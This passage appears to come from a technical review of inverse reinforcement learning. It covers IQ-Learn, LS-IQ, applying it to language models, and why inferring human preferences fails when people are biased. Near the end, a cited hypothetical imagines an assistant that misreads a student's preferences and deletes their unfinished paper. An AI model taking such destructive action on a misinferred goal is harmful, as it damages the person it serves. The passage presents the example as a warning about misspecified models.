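According to the appendix, the Hopper figure compares total rewards over whole episodes, after training on ten demonstrations. By the same measure, GAIL scored 0.90 and SQIL scored 0.72. SQIL assigns a reward of 1 to the demonstrator's steps and 0 to the learner's, so a reward that depends only on who took the step can do fairly well.

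Adding up an episode hides most potential shaping. If the learned reward differs from the true one by v(s) − γv(s'), then over T steps the totals differ by

v(s₀) + (1 − γ) [v(s₁) + … + v(s_{T−1})] − γ v(s_T).

With γ = 0.99, only 1% of each intermediate value remains in the total. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps with an average true reward of 3.5 per step, and v alternates between 0 and 10 as the robot goes up and down. Shaping then alternately raises and lowers the rewards by about 10, almost three times the average true reward, but the total only changes from 3,500 to about 3,550. This change is about the same in every episode of that length, and a constant shift doesn't affect the correlation.

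Differences in episode length can raise the correlation further. A Hopper episode ends early if the robot falls, so any reward that is positive on most steps gives longer episodes higher totals.

The 0.99 is therefore good evidence that the learned reward separates successful attempts from poor ones, which is useful for judging new attempts in the same simulator. It is weak evidence about the cost of any particular action. Comparing the learned and true rewards at individual steps would be more informative, provided the true reward was not first adjusted to suit the penalty.

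Garg and colleagues also compared IQ-Learn with the classical maximum-entropy method on a small grid. The two methods recovered very similar rewards, and IQ-Learn was more than three times faster. This agreement confirms that learning only a Q-function works as a shortcut, but not that either reward is the demonstrator's own, because the classical method has the same ambiguity.

### Using the reward somewhere else

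Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which prevents straightforward use in a new environment. The rewards are computed from a Q-function that has the old environment's transitions built into it. Computing a reward also requires knowing or sampling the next state. They suggest training an explicit reward model on the Q-function's output, but a model trained this way would reproduce whatever shaping the penalty had selected.

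They also propose a version for rewards that depend only on the state. It averages over the learner's own actions instead of the demonstrator's, so it needs only a record of the demonstrator's states. If the reward does depend only on the state and the transitions link the states suitably, the choice of penalty should matter much less. Their evidence for the learned rewards is a picture of a maze, where the reward is high on every side of the target, as it should be if it doesn't depend on the direction of travel.

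This version needs more data to imitate well. With ten demonstrations instead of one, its score rose from 2,507 to 3,465 on Hopper and from 20 to 220 on the lunar lander.

### LS-IQ and rewards that label who acted

Garg and colleagues' derivation penalises rewards only on the demonstrator's steps. This was unstable on MuJoCo, so they penalised the learner's steps too. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) analysed the effect of this change in *LS-IQ* and built a more stable method on it.

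With equal weight on both sets of steps, they show that the search for Q is equivalent to minimising

½ E_D[(r(s,a) − 1/c)²] + ½ E_π[(r(s,a) + 1/c)²],

plus an entropy term that doesn't affect the update of Q for a fixed policy. Here c is the strength of the penalty. This is ordinary least squares with two labels. The method pushes the implied reward towards 1/c on the demonstrator's steps and towards −1/c on the learner's. When both take the same action in the same state, the best answer is a weighted average of the labels:

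r(s,a) = (1/c) × [d_D(s,a) − d_π(s,a)] / [d_D(s,a) + d_π(s,a)]

where d_D and d_π are the shares of steps on which the demonstrator and the learner take action a in state s.

In the original IQ-Learn, the best reward against a given learner has a similar formula, 2α(1 − d_π/d_D), where d_π and d_D are discounted shares. The table compares the two formulas for α = 1 and c = 1.

| Demonstrator's visits : learner's visits | IQ-Learn | LS-IQ |
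|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 : 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 : 3 | −4 | −0.50 |
| 1 : 100 | −198 | −0.98 |
| 0 : 1 | no lower limit | −1 |

Early in training, a learner spends much of its time in states the demonstrator rarely or never visits. IQ-Learn's rewards can then become very large, and so can its Q-function. LS-IQ's rewards, by contrast, always lie between −1/c and 1/c.

#### Why equal visits give a reward of zero

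In both formulas, the reward is zero wherever the learner and the demonstrator visit equally often. If a driver avoids a steep road and the learner has come to avoid it just as much, the steep road gets a reward of zero, and so does a flat road that both use every day. The reward measures how the learner differs from the driver at that point in training, not how much the driver dislikes hills.

If the learner matched the demonstrator everywhere, every inferred reward would be zero. Ng and Russell observed that a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour by someone who always takes the best action, so the inferred rewards would contain no information about the demonstrator's cost.

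The entropy bonus keeps the reward from going to zero everywhere. If it did, a learner that receives the bonus would choose at random and no longer match the demonstrator. The learner instead ends up slightly more random than the demonstrator, and the remaining differences between their visits produce just enough reward to keep it from becoming more random. In the example with γ = 0 and α = 1, the learner moves in 72.3% of visits instead of 80%, so the reward for moving is 2(1 − 0.723/0.80), or about 0.19.

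So the fitted reward does contain information about preferences, but it comes from a small mismatch whose size depends on the weight of the bonus. Garg and colleagues found that a weight of 0.01 worked well on the robots. At that weight, with γ = 0, the reward gap for someone who moves in 80% of visits would be 0.014 instead of 1.39, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1 in LS-IQ when c = 1. A small error in the estimated visits could easily be larger. This hardly matters for imitation, where the aim is to make the mismatch as small as possible.

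#### What happens after the end

An *absorbing state* is one that the process never leaves, such as the state of a robot that has fallen over. IQ-Learn gives these states a value of zero, which biases the learner. If most rewards are negative, the learner favours ending the episode, and if most are positive, it avoids ending the episode even where the demonstrator would stop.

LS-IQ instead assumes that the final state keeps giving the same reward forever, so its value is 1/(c(1 − γ)) when the demonstrator reaches it and −1/(c(1 − γ)) when the learner does. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, a fall has a value of −100 for the learner. Al-Hafez and colleagues tested this on a task where a point has to reach a green area while avoiding a red one. Entering the red area ends the episode, and the demonstrator never does so. The learner reached the green area consistently with the LS-IQ value, but not when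 the final state was given a value of zero.

The correction makes sense for imitation, but it shows how far the method has moved from inferring a cost, since the same final state is worth 100 or −100 depending on who reached it. An observer of real people would have to decide what the end of a treatment or the sale of a car is worth to those people, because that value affects the rewards of the actions that lead there.

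#### A fixed target for the demonstrator

Al-Hafez and colleagues make one more change, which they justify only by intuition. If every step the demonstrator takes has a reward of 1/c, then every action the demonstrator takes should have a Q-value of 1/(c(1 − γ)). LS-IQ uses this value as a fixed target instead of calculating the target from V(s'). They acknowledge that this biases the method towards the demonstrator's data and that the new problem is no longer equivalent to the original. But the change improved performance significantly, while adding a correction to the policy update that the theory requires had little effect.

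The fixed target removes information when a person's choices vary. The person in the two-state world sometimes moves and sometimes stays, so both actions in state A get the same target, and so do both actions in state B. The Q-value differences that reveal the person's preferences can then come only from the part of the objective that covers the learner's steps.

LS-IQ matched or outperformed IQ-Learn, GAIL, SQIL and another adversarial method on simulated robots with 1, 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations. The tasks included a new one, in which a model of the Atlas humanoid had to walk. When Al-Hafez and colleagues hid the demonstrator's actions and trained a model to guess them from successive states, the scores stayed close to those with the actions visible. All of these scores measure how well the learner performs under the task's true reward, so they support LS-IQ as an imitation method but don't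 show how close its learned reward is to the true one.

### Learning what to avoid

*UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) reverses the method. It assumes the observer has a small set of demonstrations to avoid, such as unsafe driving, and a larger unlabelled set that mixes good and bad. Its objective favours low rewards for the bad demonstrations and a policy that differs from them as much as possible. The softmax still gives the best policy for each Q-function, but the objective in Q is neither convex nor concave, so it is no longer guaranteed to have a single peak.

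Their method did better than earlier ones on simulated tasks with safety constraints, but its reward isn't an estimate of anyone's preferences. An unsafe driver was also trying to achieve something, perhaps to arrive on time, and a reward that is low wherever that driver went doesn't reveal that goal. The method uses the same Q-function and inverse Bellman operator as IQ-Learn, so using them doesn't by itself guarantee that a method recovers a person's cost.

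*RIZE* (2025) proposes adaptive regularisation for imitation learning. It describes the same one-to-one correspondence between Q-functions and rewards, and describes IQ-Learn as applying a squared penalty to the rewards its Q-function implies. By Kang's argument, any change to the penalty can change which of the equivalent rewards the method returns.

### Language models fitted to human text

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far can serve as the state and the next token as the action. The transitions are then deterministic, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. The people who wrote the training text are the demonstrators. Ordinary training is behaviour cloning, because it raises the probability of each token they wrote.

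Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply IQ-Learn to this setting. They rewrite its objective in terms of the policy and the state value, and minimise the average over the human text of

−log π(a|s) + λ [log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s')]².

The first term is the ordinary training loss. Since log π(a|s) + V(s) equals Q(s,a), the bracket contains the implied reward. λ sets the strength of the penalty, so λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Kang starts from the other direction and reaches the same result, that inverse reinforcement learning of this kind is maximum likelihood plus a penalty that links successive states.

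#### Effects on the text

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned models with between 250 million and 3 billion parameters on summarisation, school mathematics and translation. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty improved task performance slightly but consistently and made the models' answers to the same prompt more varied. On the smallest subsets of one summarisation dataset, ordinary training overfitted and performance fell, but performance held steady with the penalty. The penalty increased the time per update from 189 to 196 milliseconds on the smallest model and from 1,031 to 1,355 milliseconds on the largest.

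#### Do the rewards measure quality?

Nobody knows the true reward behind human writing, so Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the recovered rewards with standard quality scores such as ROUGE and BLEU, which measure a text's overlap with a human-written reference. They had the models generate complete answers, added up the token rewards in each, and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and the scores.

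| Task | Quality score | IQ-Learn | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Summarising posts | ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| English to German | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics | Correct answer, with calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The improvement is large for summaries and translations. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that it is small for mathematics because the score depends only on the final number, which makes the rewards for most tokens irrelevant.

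These figures come from a version of the method that also trains on some of the model's own answers, which was needed to get consistent correlations across the tasks. The model's early answers receive low rewards and the human text high ones, so the reward partly measures how much a text resembles human writing rather than the model's. ROUGE and BLEU also measure resemblance to human writing. The correlations therefore show that the reward is a useful signal of quality on these tasks, but not that it represents what the writers were trying to achieve.

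#### Token rewards add up to the log-likelihood

As with Hopper, the comparison uses totals, and for text the effect of adding up is exact if there is no discounting. With γ = 1, the reward for a token is log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s'). Adding these over a text cancels the value of every intermediate state:

total reward = log-likelihood of the text + V(prompt) − V(finished text)

For example, suppose the model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the prompt has a value of 3, and the finished text has a value of 0. The log-likelihood is ln 0.1 = −2.30, so the total reward is 3 − 2.30 = 0.70. The table shows how the individual rewards depend on the value after the first token.

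| Value after one token | Reward for the first token | Reward for the second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | −0.61 | 0.70 |
| 10 | −7.69 | 8.39 | 0.70 |

With a value of 1, the first token looks like the better choice of the two, but with a value of 10, it looks like a serious mistake that the second token corrects. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the writer's choices which description is correct.

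The same calculation works for any language model, even one trained without a penalty. Before the softmax, the model computes a score for every next token, and these scores can serve as Q-values. But ordinary training determines only the differences between the scores in each state. Their overall level in each state, and therefore the reward calculated for each token, is a by-product of the network's starting weights and the way it was trained.

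V(prompt) is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If all finished texts also have the same value, such as zero, the total reward ranks the answers exactly as their log-likelihood does and adds no information about what makes an answer good. A false statement that many people repeat can easily have a higher likelihood than a correction that few people write.

The results of Wulfmeier and colleagues are still possible, but the subtraction adds no information about quality, so that information must come from one of three other sources. First, the penalty and the model's own answers change the probabilities, so the log-likelihood can track quality better under the new model than under the old one. Second, the terms for the prompt and the finished text can vary between test examples. Third, if γ is below 1, a fraction 1 − γ of each intermediate value stays in the total.

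Suppose finished texts all have the same value and γ = 1. If a policy is trained further on these token rewards with an entropy bonus of weight 1, the best policy is the model the rewards came from. Without the bonus, the best policy always gives the answer that is most probable under that model.

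## What happens when the human is not a noisy optimiser?

All the methods so far assume that a person's choices follow a Q-function, and that this Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation for the real world. The person may choose erratically, but better actions must still be more likely. The person must also know where each action leads and weight the future by a fixed discount factor. People break these assumptions systematically. They overlook options, misjudge how long a task will take and give in to temptations they had planned to resist. More data averages out random mistakes, but a softmax model treats systematic mistakes as preferences.

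*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. A model that doesn't allow for this mistake has to attribute the behaviour to something else, such as a preference for working late at night.

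### A planner and a reward

Could an observer infer people's mistakes and goals at the same time? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate them. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains everything about how the person decides, including their biases. The observer sees only the policy that results. The argument has six steps:

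1. Suppose the observer already knows the person's policy in every situation, so that further observation adds nothing.
2. For any reward whatsoever, some planner turns it into this policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.
3. The policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward.
4. A natural remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, the planner and reward with the shortest computer program. But any pair that explains the policy can be used to compute it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
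5. Some absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy. In one, the planner ignores the reward, which is zero everywhere. In another, the person cares only about the present moment and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do.
6. A realistic pair has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic pair is therefore probably more complex than the absurd ones.

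A preference for simplicity would then lead the observer to an absurd explanation. This preference also can't determine the sign of the reward. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. In the two-state world, someone who gains 2.77 from being in B and usually chooses well behaves exactly like someone who loses 2.77 from being in B and usually chooses badly.

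Observing the person in a second environment can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it doesn't help here, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce the person's behaviour in both environments.

An assistant that doesn't know the reward also can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy the assistant follows, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

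### Replies to the argument

The sixth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational and that nobody has found a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the realistic pair has a very short program.

But even if we reject the sixth step, simplicity gives us little reason to prefer the realistic pair. Suppose that pair is the shortest description of the person's behaviour. We can turn it into an absurd pair by adding a few lines that compute the policy and then ignore the reward. In any ordinary programming language, the realistic pair would be shorter by only those few lines, and its mirror image with the opposite reward would be about as short.

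A better reply is to accept that the observer needs assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The softmax rule is one such assumption. Under it, people are more likely to take better actions, which rules out the mirror image but leaves no room for systematic bias.

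Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. If Alice calls a bet in poker, she may want to win and believe that her cards are better than Bob's. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and believe from his confident play that he has the stronger hand. The call is the same either way, but an observer who could see whether she was calculating odds or reading Bob's manner could tell the difference. The observer would need to know what the steps in her reasoning represent, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

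### Learning biases across tasks

Shah and colleagues tested whether a few such assumptions are enough to learn a person's planner from data. They assumed that the person plans the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two assumptions, either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

One approach represents the person's planner as a neural network whose structure imitates Bellman backups. When the rewards are known for some tasks, it trains the network on those tasks and then searches for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in the others. When no rewards are known, it first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the behaviour.

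The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids. One planned optimally, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each also had a noisy version that chose actions by softmax. The table shows the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earns, on average, when it plans with the inferred reward.

| How the observer models planning | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
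|---|---|---|
| Assumes the best action, neural planner | 87 | 47 |
| Assumes softmax choice, neural planner | 75 | 85 |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 87 | 86 |
| Learns the planner from an arbitrary start | 3 | 3 |
| Uses a fixed model with exact soft backups | 96 | 48 |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the inaccuracy of a neural planner outweighs the benefit of learning biases. For an optimal demonstrator, exact backups earned 98% of the maximum reward, while the planner learned from known rewards earned only 87%. Their conclusion holds for all the demonstrators without noise, but the learned planners did much better than the exact model for most of the noisy ones. Real people are noisy, so the full results favour learning biases more than the paper's conclusion suggests.

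The planner trained from an arbitrary start illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It predicted actions on new grids most accurately, with 72% accuracy for the optimal demonstrator compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. An observer can therefore predict a person's actions well without having separated the person's goals from their planning.

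### False beliefs about what actions do

Some people plan well but are wrong about the world. Their Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation for the transitions they expect rather than the real ones. If the observer uses the real transitions in the inverse Bellman operator, the error in the recovered reward is

γ × (the average of V(s') the person expects − the real average of V(s')).

This error remains even if the observer knows every Q-value exactly.

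In the two-state world, suppose the person gets a reward of 2.77 for either action in A and nothing in B, but mistakenly believes that "move" keeps the current state and "stay" switches it. With γ = 0.5, they choose "move" on 80% of visits to A, trying to remain there, and "stay" on 80% of visits to B, trying to leave. The person in the original record chose the same actions at the same rates. An observer who assumes that reward depends only on the state and that the person understands the actions would conclude that they prefer B by 2.77, which is the correct size but the wrong sign.

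Anyone who saw the results would soon correct such a simple mistake, but mistakes about complicated systems can last longer. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) cites a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how objects move. Someone who does this can steer a drone into a wall without meaning to.

People may also fail to notice things. A driver who passes close to a cyclist they haven't seen reveals little about how much they care about cyclists. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues estimate such attentional biases from actions by combining a cognitive model with deep reinforcement learning (*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, 2025). They tested the method on real driving scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, but the drivers in the test were trained programs rather than people.

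### Inferring beliefs from known rewards

An observer who knows the reward can solve the Bellman equation for the person's beliefs about transitions. Reddy and colleagues do this with a method they call inverse soft Q-learning. The later method IQ-Learn shares that name but infers rewards.

The observer watches the person perform several tasks with known rewards. Each task i has its own Q-function, Q_i, but all the tasks share one set of expected transitions, T. The fit minimises

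−Σ log π_i(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s,a)²,

where δ_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) − E_T[r_i(s,a,s') + γV_i(s')].

The first sum fits the Q-functions to the recorded choices. The second runs over states and actions and penalises δ_i, the Bellman error under the transitions the person expects, with ρ setting the strength of the penalty. With this fit, an observer who knew that the person in the two-state world liked A could explain their choices only by inferring that they expect "move" to be the better way to stay in A.

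A person's behaviour on a single task usually fits many possible beliefs about what their actions do. For example, the person might think that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use tasks with different goals, since that belief can't explain why the person acts differently when the goal moves. They can also assume that the person's only mistake is expecting one action to have the effect of another.

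In simulation, an agent on a 7-by-7 grid had a scrambled understanding of its controls. Standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the agent's reward from the real transitions, but recovered it accurately using the agent's inferred beliefs about them. Learning the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first and then the reward.

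#### A study with 12 people

The user study tested whether inferring people's beliefs could help them play *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in varying order. They often crashed without assistance, as if they underestimated gravity. Their choices best fit a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one.

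The assistance inferred where the player expected each action to take the craft, then took the action that would bring it closest to that state in the real game. With this assistance, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

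This is good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence that the inferred beliefs were right. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which could make the game easier whatever the players believed, and nobody could measure their actual beliefs. The study didn't try to recover an unknown reward from the human players, so only the simulation provides evidence that corrected beliefs lead to better rewards.

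### Comparing short sequences of events

A different kind of data can separate goals from beliefs without tasks whose rewards are known. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, consider people who compare two short sequences of states and actions and say which they prefer. They assume that the person scores each sequence by its *bootstrapped return*:

r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1},a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

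A sequence's score is the total reward within it plus the value V that the person places on its final state. The probability of preferring one sequence to another depends on the difference between their scores, as in the softmax rule. V can be mistaken, and the fit doesn't force it to satisfy a Bellman equation for the real world.

Suppose a person wants a robot to reach treasure at the right edge of a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. The person may prefer a sequence that ends at the left edge. A model that assumes the person's beliefs are correct would infer a reward for being there. With the bootstrapped return, the fit can instead give the left edge a high value V but a low reward.

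The method can tell these apart because each sequence shows what happened, whereas actions alone don't show what the person expected. If two sequences end in the same state, V(s_T) cancels and the comparison depends only on the rewards within the sequences. The comparisons must also include different starting states. Otherwise, in a deterministic world, potential shaping could change the rewards and V together without affecting any preference.

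Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under their axioms, the comparisons determine the reward up to a positive scale and a constant. They tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who had the same goal, one of whom believed the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated people followed the assumed scoring rule. If real people instead judge how good each action was under their mistaken beliefs, the recovered reward can again mix beliefs with goals.

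### The wrong discount factor

An observer usually has to assume how far ahead a person looks, and the recorded choices may fit any assumption equally well. In the two-state world, changing the assumed discount factor changes the inferred reward but leaves the score gap at 1.39.

| Assumed discount factor | Extra reward for being in B, if only the state matters | Reward for moving from A, if staying has reward 0 |
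|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.86 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 13.86 |
| 0.99 | 1.40 | 138.63 |

If the reward depends only on the state, a more patient person doesn't need to like B as much for moving there to be worthwhile. If staying has a reward of 0, the pattern reverses, because patience makes people more reluctant to use up the pleasant move.

With only two states, the mistake changes how strongly the person seems to like or dislike B, but not which of the two it is. In a larger world, it can change which state the person seems to like best. They may choose one state over another because it is pleasant or because it leads somewhere better, and the assumed discount factor determines how much of the choice the model attributes to each reason.

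Assuming the wrong discount factor can also lead to wrong predictions. Suppose the person's true discount factor is 0.5, their cost depends only on the state, and moves from A start to fail half the time. They will attempt to move in 70% of visits to A. An observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.9 would predict 75%, even after fitting the original record perfectly.

#### People whose discounting changes

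No fixed discount factor fits some people's choices. Shah and colleagues describe a common pattern in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. If reward is proportional to money, the first choice requires a daily discount factor above about 0.91, and the second requires one below that. *Hyperbolic discounting* models explain this reversal by discounting delays more steeply when they are close to the present.

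The soft Bellman equation assumes that the person's later choices will serve their current preferences, but a hyperbolic discounter may know that theirs won't. In Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, a demonstrator who foresees temptation takes a longer and more dangerous route around a small reward to reach a large one. A demonstrator who doesn't foresee it approaches the small reward and stops there. A model with a fixed discount factor might infer from the detour that the person dislikes the small reward, even though it tempts them.

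### People who are still learning

A person's beliefs may also change while the observer is recording their choices. Suppose someone likes B but doesn't at first know what the actions do, and moves in 50% of their first 100 visits to A. Once they have learned this, they move in 80% of the next 100. Pooling the visits gives 65%, and an observer who assumes that choices depend only on the state would infer a liking for B of 1.24 instead of 2.77. Discarding the early choices would solve the problem if the observer can tell when the learning ended.

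Someone who misperceives outcomes may never learn how often an option really succeeds, however much experience they have. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person who repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail, and who learns from each outcome but sometimes misperceives it. Suppose they recognise 90% of successes and mistake 30% of failures for successes. An option that really succeeds 50% of the time will then seem to succeed 60% of the time. An unbiased person whose option really succeeds 60% of the time will make choices with the same probabilities, so we cannot distinguish the two people by passively observing their actions, however long we watch.

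The more confident a person with confirmation bias is in an option, the more likely they are to overlook its failures. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a person has a nonzero probability of choosing an inferior option forever. An observer who waits for later, well-informed choices may therefore never see them.

Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer who can intervene may be able to detect confirmation bias. The observer makes the person's favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person eventually abandons it, while someone with a strong enough prior belief in it explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test doesn't work for every kind of bias, and repeatedly causing someone to fail has a downside. They support the test with proofs and simulations rather than a study of people.

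### How much damage does a wrong model do?

Replacing the softmax model with a model of a specific bias can make the inference worse if the bias is the wrong one. Shah and colleagues cite a 2017 warning by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans that a misspecified model can lead to arbitrarily bad performance. For example, an observer who explains the graduate student's behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the unfinished paper so the student could enjoy writing it again.

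A person's bias can make their choices more informative to an observer who knows about it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) imagine two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

#### Worst cases and typical cases

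No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a discouraging answer and a more hopeful one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and those the model predicts.

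The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. For any record of behaviour and any model of the person, Hong and colleagues can construct a person who diverges from the model by as little as they like, but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible. The constructed person differs from the model only in the probabilities of the exact actions in the record. For instance, someone might strongly favour a steering angle of 10.3 degrees but have no special liking for 10.2 or 10.4. They consider such behaviour unlikely in practice.

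The hopeful result rules out such people by assuming that the log-probability of each action is *strongly concave* in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

In the two-state world, suppose the only unknown is the reward for being in B and every choice probability is between 20% and 80%. Then c is 0.04. If the model predicts that the person moves in 74% of visits, and they actually move in 80%, the divergence is about 0.01 and the limit on the squared error is 0.5. The inferred reward could be off by up to about 0.7 from its true value of 2.77. Because the limit applies to the squared error, the divergence has to fall to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself.

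Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence that results from a wrong discount factor. If the person uses γ₁ and the model uses γ₂, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)].

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, this limit is 360. By comparison, the divergence between an 80/20 split and an even one is 0.19. The formula guarantees that small enough errors do little harm, but it barely limits the harm from errors of a realistic size when people look far ahead.

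Their experiments are more encouraging. They gave simulated demonstrators false beliefs or the wrong discount factor on grids, and gave them false beliefs or stopped their training early in a version of *Lunar Lander*. Small errors in the observer's model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing *Lunar Lander* and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. As they moved the observer's model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

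The test with human data was easy, though. The only unknown was a single number, the horizontal position of the landing pad, and pooling the ten players hid any differences in their biases. There are many more ways to mistake a bias for a preference when the reward has many parameters.

#### Which errors are tolerable?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude, more pessimistically, that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have. They also reject the squared difference between rewards as a measure of error, and instead use a distance based on how rewards rank policies. Doubling every reward can produce a large squared difference without changing which policies are better.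 A tiny reward and its negative have a small squared difference, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

In their definition, a model is robust to a departure from its assumptions if it can produce the person's behaviour and every reward it could infer from that behaviour lies within a chosen distance of the true one. A model is therefore robust to a bias only if the biased person acts exactly as the model would predict for some reward close to the person's true reward.

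A wrong softmax scale passes this test because it only rescales the inferred rewards. A planner that seeks low rewards fails completely because the inferred rewards are the opposite of what the person wants. A wrong discount factor can also cause very large errors because the shaping terms no longer cancel.

Part of the disagreement with Hong and colleagues comes from the choice of distance. If only the state matters in the two-state world, someone who moves in 51% of visits to A and stays in 51% of visits to B prefers B by 0.08. Someone who does each in 49% of visits prefers A by 0.08. These people are almost identical by Hong and colleagues' measure, but as far apart as possible by Skalse and Abate's. A bias that shifts choices by two percentage points could therefore reverse the inferred preference of someone who is nearly indifferent. For someone who makes these choices in 80% of visits,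 the same shift would change the inferred preference for B from 2.77 to about 2.53 and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.
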